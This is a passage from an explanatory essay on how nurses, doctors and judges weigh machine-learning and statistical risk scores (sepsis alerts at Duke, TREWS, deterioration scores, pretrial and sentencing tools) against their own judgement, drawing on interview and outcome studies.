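If people combine evidence badly in their heads, a hospital could record their judgement and let a formula combine it with the score. Edelson, Carey and colleagues tested this in *Data vs. Intuition* with eCART, a machine-learning score from 0 to 100 that predicts deterioration from 27 vital signs and laboratory results. When a patient's score was high, nurses recorded their judgement as either "stable/expected" or "managing instability". The study included 14,265 adult patients on ordinary wards between 2019 and 2021.

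Of the patients nurses labelled unstable, 12.1 per cent deteriorated during their stay, compared with 7.0 per cent of those labelled stable. Yet adding the label to eCART lowered its AUC for deterioration within 24 hours from 0.78 to 0.75. Adding it to the Modified Early Warning Score, a simple point system for vital signs, lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.71. The label alone had an AUC of 0.56, which is little better than guessing.

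The nurses may still have known something useful. The researchers gave the label and the score equal weight, although the label was a choice between two words and the score combined 27 measurements. If "stable" counts as 0 and "unstable" as 100, a patient who scores 60 and is labeled unstable averages 80, while a patient who scores 99 and is labeled stable averages about 50. A formula that estimated the best weight from past cases might have given the label a small weight and predicted slightly better. The nurses may also have applied "unstable" mainly to patients with the highest scores, in which case the label would have added no information.

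Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, found a similar result in six New York emergency departments. At the end of triage, nurses predicted, yes or no, whether the hospital would admit the patient. Over 46,912 visits, a machine-learning model was right 86.7 per cent of the time alone and 86.2 per cent when the researchers combined it with the nurses' predictions in a simple vote.

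In this study, the score already reflected the nurses' judgement, because the model used the severity level the triage nurse assigned and the text of the triage notes. A nurse's "yes" was about 4.5 times as common among patients the hospital admitted as among the others. But much of the information behind that "yes" had probably reached the model through what the nurse had written a few minutes earlier, so the vote counted it twice.

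Judgement has added more to a score when researchers estimated its weight from data, or when the score included less of what staff knew. Arnold and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the doctors' categories with the Rothman Index, and the combination did better than either alone. The AUC was 0.73 for the index and 0.70 for the doctors, and the paper gives the combined figure as 0.75 in one place and 0.78 in another. In *Enhancing the diagnosis of functionally relevant coronary artery disease with machine learning* (2024), using regression to add physicians' estimates also improved a model for heart disease. The researchers warn that the physicians did not know how their estimates would affect the result. Physicians who knew might change their answers.

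Two studies from 2026 measured staff concern without asking staff about it. One of them, *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026), used the number of observations that nurses had charted, on the theory that nurses check a patient more often when they are worried. In records from 63,285 intensive-care admissions, this measure and the Modified Early Warning Score each had an AUC of 0.67 for predicting death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead, and a model using both reached 0.71. Some of the gain may come from the new weights that the combined model estimated for the vital signs, since the score alone kept its standard points.

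The other study, *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, used the messages that hospital staff send each other about patients. Predictions from the messages were less accurate than the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely used commercial score. But the two agreed only moderately, and combining them gave better predictions than either alone. The messages can mention agitation or difficulty speaking, which staff don't always enter in the record and early warning scores rarely use.

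Outside hospital wards too, adding clinicians' judgement to a model does not always improve its predictions. In *Improving event prediction using general practitioner clinical judgement*, general practitioners' assessments improved a model's predictions of events over the next 30 and 90 days. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists' predictions did not improve a model of which patients would stop injuring themselves. Accuracy was 67 per cent without the therapists' predictions and 65 per cent with them, but the trial was small and the difference could easily be chance.

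Edelson and colleagues suggest trying a more detailed measure than two labels. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) used one in *The fifth vital sign?*, in which nurses rated their worry on a five-point scale at the start of each shift and whenever it changed. Asking nurses what they have noticed might be better still, because their worry may come from a fast pulse, which is already included in the score, or from something the score leaves out, such as mottled skin.

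### What does this score already contain?

Before staff add anything to a score, they need to know whether the score already accounts for it. They can start with the tool's list of inputs. The Public Safety Assessment already counts recent missed hearings, so a judge who sees one in the file should not raise the defendant's score because of it. The tool does not count employment, so a steady job may be new evidence. A judge's private information is whatever still bears on the risk after accounting for the listed inputs.

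In hospital, staff can also use the list to find signs worth checking. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need*, from 2026, compared eight bedside observations with NEWS, a common early warning score that uses vital signs. The observations had an AUC of 0.79 for death within 24 hours, against 0.71 for NEWS. The signs the study recommends checking include skin changes and how long colour takes to return after the skin is pressed, neither of which NEWS uses. The study also recommends checking for changes in mental state, but NEWS already includes consciousness, so a nurse who adds confusion to a NEWS score may be counting it twice. The patients were unusually ill, and 93 per cent had a NEWS score high enough to call for an urgent review, which limited how well the score could distinguish between them.

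Staff also need to know whether the sign was counted in this patient's score, because a listed input can be missing. A fever is new evidence if it began after the last update or if nobody entered it. Wan and colleagues gave a missing vital sign zero points, the same as a normal one, because nurses often do this when they add up the score by hand. In the Allegheny hotline, a fault had the same effect on families' histories. The doctor who multiplied the odds by 4 would have been roughly right if the patient's temperature had been missing from the score.

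With some scores, staff can't easily tell whether, or how heavily, a sign has already been counted. The Rothman Index's formula is a trade secret, so staff can find out what kinds of data it uses but not how much each one counts. When a model uses triage notes, a nurse can't easily tell which of her words affected the result. For the few signs that staff most often want to add, a hospital could use its own records to publish, for each range of scores, how many in 100 patients with the sign deteriorated and how many in 100 without it did.

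## Acting on a score as a team in hospital

The person who first sees a hospital score is often not the one who can act on it. A nurse may watch the screen while a doctor elsewhere decides about antibiotics. The doctor must judge both the score and the nurse's account of it. Researchers have followed one score through this process at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina.

### From a red card to treatment at Duke

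Sendak, Futoma and colleagues' *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2020) describes Sepsis Watch, a system their team built for Duke's emergency department. Each hour, a machine-learning model uses vital signs, laboratory results, medication and medical history to score every adult patient's likelihood of meeting the hospital's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours.

Each patient appears on a tablet as a coloured card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium and red for high. A black card means the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. Rapid response nurses, who usually help with emergencies around the hospital, watch the tablet from outside the department. For every red or black card, a nurse phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracks the standard package of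 tests and drugs until staff complete it. If the doctor disagrees, the nurse moves the card to a "screened" page. The nurse is not allowed to diagnose sepsis or start treatment, and the doctors do not see the tablet.

A card turns red when the score passes 60 per cent, but only 20 per cent of patients above that cut-off had sepsis. A nurse who read out such a score as the patient's chance of sepsis would therefore overstate the average risk at least threefold. Reporting the colour instead avoids this mistake, but a doctor who hears "high risk" still has to know that it means about a one in five chance.

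Duke chose phone calls because an earlier pop-up alert had failed. For some high-risk patients it appeared more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), an anthropologist's study of the project before its launch, reports a lower figure, with nurses dismissing 63 per cent of the earlier system's alerts.

### How nurses present a score to a doctor

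A few months after the launch, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Four of the 15 had helped to develop the system, so the group may have viewed it more favourably than their colleagues did.

The nurses had instructions to call doctors, but they worked out for themselves how to do it. Before phoning, they opened the patient's chart, a step the designers had not planned. One nurse described a typical call, in which the nurse mentions the patient's cough and the tests and antibiotics the doctor has already ordered, then asks, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The details show the doctor that the nurse has read the chart as well as the colour of the score. Nurses also grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes, asked whether it was a good time to talk, and managed the feelings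 of people who outranked them. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" in *Repairing Innovation* and argue that hospitals tend to overlook it.

Nurses often delayed the call until more results had reached the chart and they felt confident enough to phone, although the model already predicted well in a patient's first hour. Waiting gives a nurse a better case to present, but the patient may lose some of the time that the early warning was supposed to gain.

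Doctors told Sandhu that they paid more attention to a person than to a pop-up. They also found the nurse's calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new. If a doctor was resuscitating somebody, the nurse might wait an hour or two for an answer. The doctor then had to find the patient's own nurse and junior doctor to pass the message on.

Doctors seldom seem to have started treatment on the basis of the score alone. They were reluctant to treat patients who looked stable, which frustrated nurses, because the purpose was to act before a patient became unstable. The nurses did not insist. "They are the physician," one said, adding that she or he was only "looking at a computer screen". But some doctors who distrusted a score watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner, and counting only the calls that ended in agreement would miss this effect.

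In the early weeks, some doctors asked the nurses whether the calls had to do with lawsuits. These doctors worried that a family could sue them if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. That worry gives a doctor a reason to treat that is unrelated to the patient's risk.

### Why the doctors thought less of the score than the nurses did

The nurses praised the model's accuracy, while the doctors complained of false alarms and missed cases. One doctor had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. The two groups may have disagreed partly because they counted different things as a success. For example, the tablet might show 100 red cards when the doctors have already made up their minds about 65 of the patients.

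| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor has already started treatment or ruled sepsis out | 15 | 50 |
| Doctor has not yet decided | 5 | 30 |

A nurse sees 20 correct warnings. The doctors get 100 calls, and only five of them can lead to earlier treatment. Both could describe the same model honestly and disagree about whether it was any good. (The nurses had also received data on the programme's successes, which several doctors said they would like to see.)

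Duke later stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. In this invented example, that leaves 35 calls and raises the share that are useful from one in 20 to one in seven, without any change to the model.

One doctor complained that whenever they ordered blood cultures, which test for infection, a call from Sepsis Watch seemed to follow an hour later. The doctor concluded that the model gave cultures too much weight. Sandhu did not test this theory. If it was right, the call partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion of infection, and a doctor who took it as an independent second opinion would count that suspicion twice.

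### Mistaken theories about the tool

Doctors sometimes asked the nurses why a patient was high risk, but the nurses could not say because the model gives no reasons. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nurses, told WIRED for its article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

Staff filled the gap with their own theories. According to the same article, Elish's fieldwork at the hospital found that one nurse believed the system searched the medical record for keywords, which it does not. A doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians.

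Because of these mistakes, the nurse might dismiss a correct warning after finding that the notes mention "infection" only to rule it out, and the doctor's colleagues might treat a patient whom the bedside evidence shows to be well. Elish's examples show what people believed, but it is unclear whether those beliefs changed any patient's care.

The developers revised their training and documentation in response to feedback from the nurses. They had also written a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on drug labels, which warns that a high score is not a diagnosis. Sendak and colleagues think that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience. They did not prioritise making the model explainable, because regulations promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause. They also point out that doctors already use laboratory tests they don't fully understand.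 The comparison is reasonable but limited, because a doctor can usually repeat a test that gives a surprising result, while rerunning the model on the same recorded facts will give the same score.

### Setting an alert beside one's own diagnosis

Another sepsis system, TREWS, sends its alerts to doctors and nurses through the patient's electronic record, without a nurse to relay them. The doctor must confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until there is more information. The alert page lists the measurements the model used and stars the most important. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital where the system had been running for at least six months.

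The doctors said the alert prompted them to consider sepsis, and they then relied on their own examination. It might "make you think of [an] alternative diagnosis", but they did not think this meant it had swayed them. One emergency doctor said, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see." Some staff called it a "second pair of eyes" that helped them choose which patient to see next. This is a modest and probably safe use of a score, because a false alarm changes the order in which patients are seen but not their treatment.

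But people sometimes misjudge what has influenced them. In Green and Chen's experiment on pretrial and loan decisions, participants changed how they weighed risk, apparently without noticing. So the doctors' accounts are better evidence of how they think a diagnosis should work than of how the alert affected their own diagnoses.

Few of the clinicians understood the model. It had learned combinations of signs from past patients, but some clinicians assumed that it checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert did. A clinician who assumed this might reject a correct alert because each measurement looked acceptable on its own. The clinicians did not think that understanding the calculation for a particular patient would change their decisions, and they had little time to study the starred measurements. They trusted the system because they had seen it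 work or because a respected colleague had recommended it.

Across five hospitals and two years, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient visits. Staff entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of them, 53 per cent within an hour. Henry and colleagues cite response rates of 6 to 45 per cent for most such systems. Of the evaluated alerts, 38 per cent were for patients with confirmed sepsis, or about three false alarms for every two correct ones. Duke's cut-off for a red card produced four false alarms for every correct one, although the two ratios are not strictly comparable because the patients and definitions differed.

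TREWS also waited for a sign of organ trouble before alerting anyone. Doctors had asked for this so that they would have something to check at the bedside. Waiting makes an alert easier to believe but gives less early warning. Duke's doctors, by contrast, got calls about patients who still looked well, and the nurses then delayed warnings too, until about when they felt able to defend them.

### A score as permission to call for help

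*Beyond statistical prediction* (2013), an interview study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, gives the best evidence that a score can be useful to a team even when it predicts poorly. Nurses at the hospital added up an early warning score by hand, usually every four hours. A score of 9 prompted them to call an emergency team, though any clinician could call the team about any concern. The researchers interviewed 27 nurses and 30 doctors, and chose 47 of them because the score had recently failed for one of their patients, either by staying low before the child got worse or by rising when nothing was wrong.

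These staff still valued the score. New nurses used the form to look up the normal heart rate or blood pressure for a child's age, which many had not learned while training with adults. One nurse admitted that you can explain away a bad sign if you want things to be fine, and said that having to write the score down prompted second thoughts.

Above all, the score helped nurses get doctors to take their concerns seriously. One doctor contrasted a nurse who says "I just have a bad feeling" with one who can add that the score "has gone to a 9". A nurse said that a high score persuades doctors that "It is not just you freaking out." Because the score is calculated from vital signs the nurse has just measured, it adds little to what the nurse already knows, but it gives the doctor a reason to come that does not depend on trusting the nurse.

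The same arrangement can work against a worried nurse when the score is low. Wan and colleagues note that nurses find it hard to justify their concern when the score has not reached the model's trigger level. In Philadelphia, the score barely rose in some children with sudden seizures or worrying changes in mental state. Staff also found it unhelpful for chronically ill children whose scores were always high, much as nurses in the neonatal unit found the familiar spikes unhelpful.

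Whether the nurse has seen the patient also matters. In Philadelphia, the nurse at the bedside was already worried, and the score supported her concern. At Duke, the nurse had the score but had not seen the doctor's patient, and so had less standing to insist. An article from MIT on Katherine Kellogg's research reports that Duke's doctors resisted the tool because they felt overridden, and that nurses responded by protecting the doctors' autonomy. This may have kept the programme going, but it also let doctors reject correct warnings without much argument.

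Two later systems suggest that conversations between nurses and doctors may help patients. Medical Xpress (2024) interviewed a developer of a deterioration score intended to get nurses and doctors talking. Among 963 patients with scores close to the cut-off for high risk, emergencies and transfers to intensive care fell by 10.4 per cent. Patients just above and just below a cut-off should be about equally ill, so a difference between them is probably due to the alert and what staff did about it. This comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from the conversation.

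The other system, COMPOSER, predicts sepsis and lets the nurse decide whether to involve a doctor. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses passed on about 55 per cent of the alerts, and the patients in those cases were more likely to get antibiotics on time. The calls may have sped up treatment, but nurses would naturally have called about the patients who looked sickest, and doctors might have treated those patients promptly anyway.

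### A one-year forecast for a patient in danger today

Staff who get a sepsis alert all know what the hospital wants them to consider. Danish cardiologists had less guidance when they began using CARDIAIHD, a model that predicts whether a patient admitted with acute heart disease will be alive in a year. *Personlige prognoser* (Gjødsbøl and Svendsen, 2026) uses pseudonyms for the model, the doctors and the patients. Gjødsbøl spent about 55 hours with five cardiologists in 2023 and 2024, mostly with one she calls Hans.

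The model uses up to 584 data items to place the patient in one of five coloured classes, from the best predicted one-year survival to the worst, relative to the average. Its output includes no recommendations. Doctors must still give every treatment with well-established benefits, but they may consider the forecast when deciding on follow-up, doses or treatments with weaker evidence.

One of Hans's patients, a man in his fifties, had suffered a heart attack and then several cardiac arrests in the ambulance. The model put him in the best class. This did not surprise Hans, because the model had no record of the arrests, but he judged the man's chances worse than average. At another hospital, the model gave the best class to a Romanian patient who had no medical history in the Danish system and was in cardiogenic shock, a life-threatening failure of the heart to pump enough blood. The cardiologist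 there warned that a few such mistakes are enough to make doctors lose faith in the model.

In both cases, missing information made the patient's risk look lower. The doctors recognised the error easily because the patients were obviously ill. A missing diagnosis from five years ago would be much harder to notice, since nothing about the patient's present condition would contradict the colour. To judge the score, the cardiologist now has to know what information the model lacks, extra work the developers had hoped to spare doctors.

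The model's explanations caused a different problem. Each forecast comes with up to five factors that push it towards death and five that push it towards survival. For a 72-year-old man with severe arterial disease, type 1 diabetes counted towards death, as Hans expected. But codes for another form of diabetes and for damage to the retina counted towards survival. For another patient, normal blood sugar and the absence of shoulder problems counted towards death.

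Such factors can make statistical sense. When a model has several overlapping entries for diabetes, it may divide the effect among them, so that one entry looks protective only compared with patients who share all the others. Doctors see a note on the screen that the factors are correlations and may seem illogical. The cardiologists still tended to read them as causes, because they wanted to know what they could change to help the patient, and a doctor can't act on an absence of shoulder problems. Hans feared that colleagues would reject the whole forecast because of explanations like this.

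Even a correct forecast could cover the wrong period for the person reading it. A 65-year-old patient was waiting for a heart procedure, and Hans told him they would take one day at a time. Hans's job was to get him through the next 24 hours and the days after the procedure, then move him to his local hospital to free the bed. Hans was the one looking at the score, but it might be useful to the doctors at the local hospital, who would deal with the patient's chances of living another year.

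These observations come from a few doctors, mainly one who knew the model unusually well, and they do not show whether the forecast helps patients. A randomised trial is comparing patients whose doctors can see the forecast with patients whose doctors cannot, but its results were still to come when Gjødsbøl and Svendsen published their study in June 2026.

### What goes wrong on a busy ward

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after too many useless ones. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, a survey published in January 2026, shows how it can develop. Of 80 trainee doctors, 42 found both their hospital's sepsis alert and its accompanying advice tool unhelpful. Of the 67 who objected to at least one of them, about three-quarters said alerts often appeared for patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and over two-thirds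 said septic patients already had the right orders in place. Half complained that the alert interrupted them as they opened the chart, when they had usually come to do something else.

Repeated alerts make this worse. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports 895 alerts for 406 children in one intensive care unit over three months, of which 54 per cent were repeats. If nothing about the child has changed, a second alert adds no new evidence, and a doctor who closes it unread is usually right. The doctor then gets into the habit of closing alerts unread, including those that may follow a new test result.

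A hospital can forbid staff to ignore alerts, but checking them all takes time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, said in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that roughly half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Policy requires bedside staff to check every one, and he said this takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

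Teams can also fail by following an alert when the patient needs different care. Scientific American describes an elderly woman who arrived at a Nevada emergency department with very low blood pressure and set off a sepsis alert. Following protocol, the charge nurse, who runs the shift, told a nurse named Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them instead ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure.

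Here the score supported the person with more authority, and the nurse who had examined the patient looked disobedient. The alert could have been right about sepsis, but the mistake was to go straight from a risk to a fixed treatment without asking whether the treatment was safe for this woman.

The pressure to complete a treatment package can also come from outside the ward. American hospitals must report how often they follow a federal protocol for sepsis, and the government publishes the results. In interviews, several clinicians who used TREWS worried that regulators might rely on such systems to standardise care even when a doctor disagreed, and that patients would get unnecessary treatment. For example, a doctor might order antibiotics because that is quicker than explaining to a third caller why the patient doesn't need them. The interviews don't show how often this happens.

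Staff can also pass on a score without an examination. If a doctor hands over a patient at the end of a shift as "green on the heart model", the next doctor may not learn that nobody recorded the cardiac arrests. Duke's nurses reduced this danger by reading the chart and leaving the diagnosis to a doctor who could see the patient. They told Sandhu that the job required good clinical judgement, because a nurse unfamiliar with sepsis might rely too much on the model. A caller could explain the limits by saying, "Red card, about one in five of these have sepsis, and I haven't seen her."

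### Which older tools hospitals have replaced

Hospitals and vendors have dropped or revised some of the worst alerts. The hospital that adopted TREWS turned off its old rule-based alert, which one doctor remembered as "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test after the doctor had ruled out sepsis. Similar rules at other hospitals were right less than 20 per cent of the time. Epic, which supplies many American hospitals' electronic records, has released a second version of its widely used sepsis model. Evaluations had found the first version much less accurate than advertised, although Epic says studies in clinical settings showed better outcomes with it. UC Davis Health tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that alerted nurses to changes in vital signs, for about a year but decided against it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

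Newer models have not replaced simple scores everywhere. NEWS2 is still the standard across NHS England, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, published in February 2026. The score produces many false positives and uses only vital signs, leaving out age, frailty and laboratory results. Nurses who phone a doctor about a high score can therefore add useful information by mentioning these in the same call.

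## Using and setting aside scores in court hearings

A judge at a pretrial hearing has a few minutes to consider the score, in public, and must rule before the next case begins. The lawyers on each side may want to use the score too. At Duke, a nurse could wait until a doctor was free to talk, and the doctor could examine the patient again an hour later.

At the hearing, a pretrial officer presents the score, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each propose an outcome, and the judge then talks through the case before ruling. The judge can detain the defendant, release them with conditions such as cash bail or electronic monitoring, or release them on a promise to return. Court staff told Esthappan that hearings took from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, and most often about five. Before the hearing, judges have only the police account of the arrest. In three of the four courts Esthappan studied,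 judges described a shortage of public defenders that left many defendants to speak for themselves.

Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled these hearings in four large urban U.S. counties, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. The interviews took place by video between July 2022 and July 2023 and lasted 52 minutes on average. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and observed 50 hours of hearings, all in the Midwestern court. For the other three courts, the study therefore relies on what judges said they did.

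### When judges relied on the score

Judges relied on scores most when they had little time and little other information. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Johnson, liked having a neutral source because the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each told him only one side. Another, Judge Brown, said that when he saw a high score, he looked for the reason and decided whether he agreed. But when he had rushed into court without reading the file, he looked first at the score and used it to guess whether the prosecutor would ask for detention.

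This is understandable, but it means judges rely on a score most when they are least able to check it. The Allegheny hotline workers could open a family's records and reach a sensible decision even when the score was wrong, but a judge who has read only the score has nothing to check it against.

Very high and very low scores also carried more weight. Judge Williams found a middling score unhelpful because it put the defendant where she would expect most people to be. A score close to the base rate does leave a judge's estimate about where it started. She used extreme scores even though she doubted the tool, which relied partly on defendants' own accounts and sometimes on an incomplete criminal record.

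Judge Miller relied on the score for defendants likely to go home on a promise to return, and advised colleagues to do the same because it was "more accurate than your gut". For other defendants, Miller compared the tool to a self-driving car in which the driver should keep both hands on the wheel.

### When they set it aside

Judges dismissed high scores that seemed to rest on old convictions or on facts, such as unemployment, that they did not think made anyone dangerous. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old defendant with about a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, a long criminal record and a high score. Pretrial staff had recommended the strictest conditions of release, but she rejected that recommendation.

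Her objection to old records can be sound. On the Public Safety Assessment's scale for new arrests, a misdemeanour conviction adds one point whether it dates from 1985 or last year. With a tool like that, a judge who looks at the dates has information that the score leaves out.

Garcia also set aside scores she thought were too low. The scores didn't account for juvenile records, victims or weapons, and she worried most about extended magazines, which let a gun hold more ammunition than usual. She called them "straight up killing machines". Several months after the interview, Esthappan watched her decide six cases in half an hour, using the same standard script as other judges. In the seventh, a man faced felony battery charges involving an extended magazine. His public defender was arguing for release, citing his low score, when Garcia interrupted and ordered him detained. She reminded the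 court about the weapon and said the charge outweighed the score.

This may be a reasonable use of private information. Most scores for new arrests count a shoplifting and a shooting the same, so a man can have a low chance of arrest and still worry a judge because of what he might do. If a judge would normally detain someone at a 25 per cent risk, and considers the feared crime five times as harmful as a typical new offence, the cut-off falls to 5 per cent. That cut-off applies only to the chance of that particular crime. A low score for any arrest means an even lower chance of a shooting, unless the magazine is a strong sign of one. Neither Garcia nor Esthappan had figures on that.

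Other courts make similar exceptions. Judges in three cities that had adopted the Public Safety Assessment early described to DeMichele and colleagues overriding it, or considering doing so, because of weapons, mental illness, or a victim's fear in a domestic violence case. *Practitioner Perceptions of the Use and Utility of Pretrial Risk Assessment*, by Terranova, Ward and colleagues, reports on 14 focus groups with 109 court staff in six counties. Many of the groups said a judge would probably override a low score in a sex offence case. Exceptions can also favour the defendant. One judge DeMichele and colleagues interviewed was inclined to release people who were often in court for public nuisance, although the tool rated them very likely to miss a hearing and did not recommend release.

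Most judges have never seen the defendant before, so they discount the score because of the kind of case it is, unlike the neonatal nurse, who knew one baby's usual scores. Discounting it can still be right, but the decision depends on general beliefs about gun cases or old records, which a court could check against its own data.

### What judges say aloud

Judges opened most of the hearings Esthappan observed by mentioning the tool, saying, "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." When a score was politically inconvenient, they said "despite the risk score" and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

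The judges were open about why they might want a score to cite. If they release someone who then hurts a person, the story may be on the news, but nobody finds out if they jail someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Judges in the Southern county had a name for this worry, which Esthappan gives as "the [local newspaper] rule". Citing a score lets a judge share the blame. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes did this when a victim opposed his decision, telling the court that the law and the score required him to set a bond.

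Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively, and that this helps them justify punitive decisions in particular. The evidence for selective citing is good, but the evidence that it favours punishment is weaker, because in Hall's example he used the score to refuse a victim who wanted the defendant locked up. Esthappan argues that judges face no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggests, which is plausible. If so, judges would need the score most when they release people and could ignore it when they detain them. Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews do not systematically show how these habits affected who went to jail.

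Lawyers also use the scores selectively. A magistrate in one of the focus groups found it "completely aggravating" that defence lawyers always argue for bond and prosecutors always argue against it, and that both often cite the score only when it helps them. This means the judge learns little when a lawyer mentions the score, since the lawyer would have argued for the same outcome anyway.

### Courts where people avoided the tools

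Esthappan's judges talked about the scores, but an earlier study by Angèle Christin of Stanford found that many judges and prosecutors did not use them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). From 2015 she gathered information on four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France, and compared them with five newsrooms in New York and Paris. Some judges and prosecutors doubted the risk tools because private companies had built them for profit. A former prosecutor told her that the output was "only as good as the input", and that the input was controversial.

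Her paper, *Algorithms in practice* (2017), describes how people kept algorithms from changing their work by dragging their feet, gaming the system or criticising it openly. Open criticism does the least damage to a score because everybody can hear it. Foot-dragging is harder to see, since the form is in the file whether or not anyone reads it. Other studies that Esthappan cites found court officers gaming a tool by adjusting their answers until its result matched their own opinion. This can mislead a judge, who takes a high score for a statistical prediction when it is partly the officer's judgement.

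Some tools leave officers plenty of discretion over the score. In the tool that Terranova and colleagues studied, five of the twelve factors rely on the defendant's own answers. If a defendant denied having an alcohol problem but had many alcohol-related offences, officers in some counties would count the problem anyway, while those in others accepted the answer. The same defendant could therefore get a different score in the next county, even if no officer was deliberately manipulating it.

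Journalists reacted to readership figures in much the same way. Their managers encouraged them to track how many people read each article, but some avoided the figures on principle, and one found it "kind of stressful" to look. The similarity suggests that at least some of the resistance in court has little to do with law or the accuracy of risk tools.

In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin compared a midsized criminal court with a large urban police department and found similar resistance. People in both places feared that the algorithms would make their skills less important and help managers watch them. They responded with foot-dragging and "data obfuscation", feeding a system bad or confusing data to make it less useful for monitoring them. Brayne and Christin argue that predictive tools move discretion to places where fewer people can see it, rather than removing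 it. For example, an officer who decides how to score an ambiguous answer has some of the power that a judge used to exercise in open court.

### A sentencing tool that judges barely noticed

Pennsylvania provides the clearest example of a tool that failed to influence judges. Since July 2020, the state's tool has scored many defendants from 0 to 18 for the risk that a court will convict them again within three years of their release from prison. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 15 judges and eight other officials in five counties. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing what they did. Others called it "useless", "boring" or "a non-thing".

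Pennsylvania's judges do not see the score. Their sentencing form displays "Additional Information" if the defendant is low or high risk, and "NA" if the risk is typical. The first label is a recommendation to get more information, usually a presentence report, which is a background investigation by the probation department. These reports were meant to help judges find people who could safely serve a sentence outside prison. An earlier version showed the score and how it compared with other people's, but the state's sentencing commission removed both after receiving more than 100 public comments, most of them hostile.

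Suppose that 12 of 60 low-risk defendants are convicted again, along with 36 of 60 high-risk defendants and 72 of 180 typical-risk defendants. The form would show "Additional Information" for both the low-risk and high-risk groups. Of those 120 people, 48 are convicted again, or 40 per cent, which is the same rate as in the typical-risk group. A judge who saw only the label would therefore learn nothing about the defendant's risk. One judge thought that colleagues might still read the label as a warning of danger.

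The recommendation was not much use either. Judges already had settled habits about presentence reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. In many counties the report contained little beyond what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant, and it could take 60 days or more. One judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". The commission's figures confirm that the rate at which judges ordered reports did not change after the tool arrived.

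Many judges barely knew the tool existed. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county used it. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Another judge had a training session running in the background while talking to Pruss, so more training might not have helped much.

Pruss approached 86 judges, and 15 agreed to take part. She expects that those 15 knew more about risk tools than most judges, which would make their lack of interest more telling. She also discloses that she regularly contributes to campaigns against such technology. However, the commission's figures independently support her main finding.

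### What judges say in surveys

Surveys give a more favourable picture. *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?* reports on a survey of court staff in 30 jurisdictions. According to Esthappan's summary, 63 per cent of the judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79 per cent said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations.

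If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16 per cent of them often decided in line with the tool but did not often agree with its scores. Some may have disliked a score but found the recommended conditions sensible. Others may have found it easier to go along with the recommendation than to explain departing from it.

Garrett and Monahan surveyed all 161 judges of Virginia's circuit courts in late 2017 and early 2018, and 85 replied. Virginia's tool recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk people convicted of drug and property crimes. About eight in ten of the respondents thought sentences for these crimes should take account of the risk of reoffending, and about as many knew the tool well. About half always or almost always considered its result, and another third usually did. When they judged risk, about half relied equally on the tool and their own experience, and a third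 relied mainly on experience.

A few judges rejected the tool. "Frankly, I pay very little attention" to the worksheets, one wrote, adding, "I also don't go to psychics." The judges' training on the tool consisted of two slides in a presentation for new judges.

Court records suggest that judges follow risk tools less than their survey answers imply. Garrett and Monahan cite a review of more than 1,500 Chicago cases in which judges' bail decisions went against a new tool 85 per cent of the time. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges had departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations in as many as 66 per cent of cases. Even in Virginia, fewer than half of the people whom the tool rated low risk got an alternative sentence. These figures come from different places and years, so they do not prove that the surveyed judges were wrong about their own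 use of the tools. But judges who volunteer for a survey may use the tools more than others do, and a judge can "consider" a score and still make almost any decision.

### Why judges resist, ignore or cite a score
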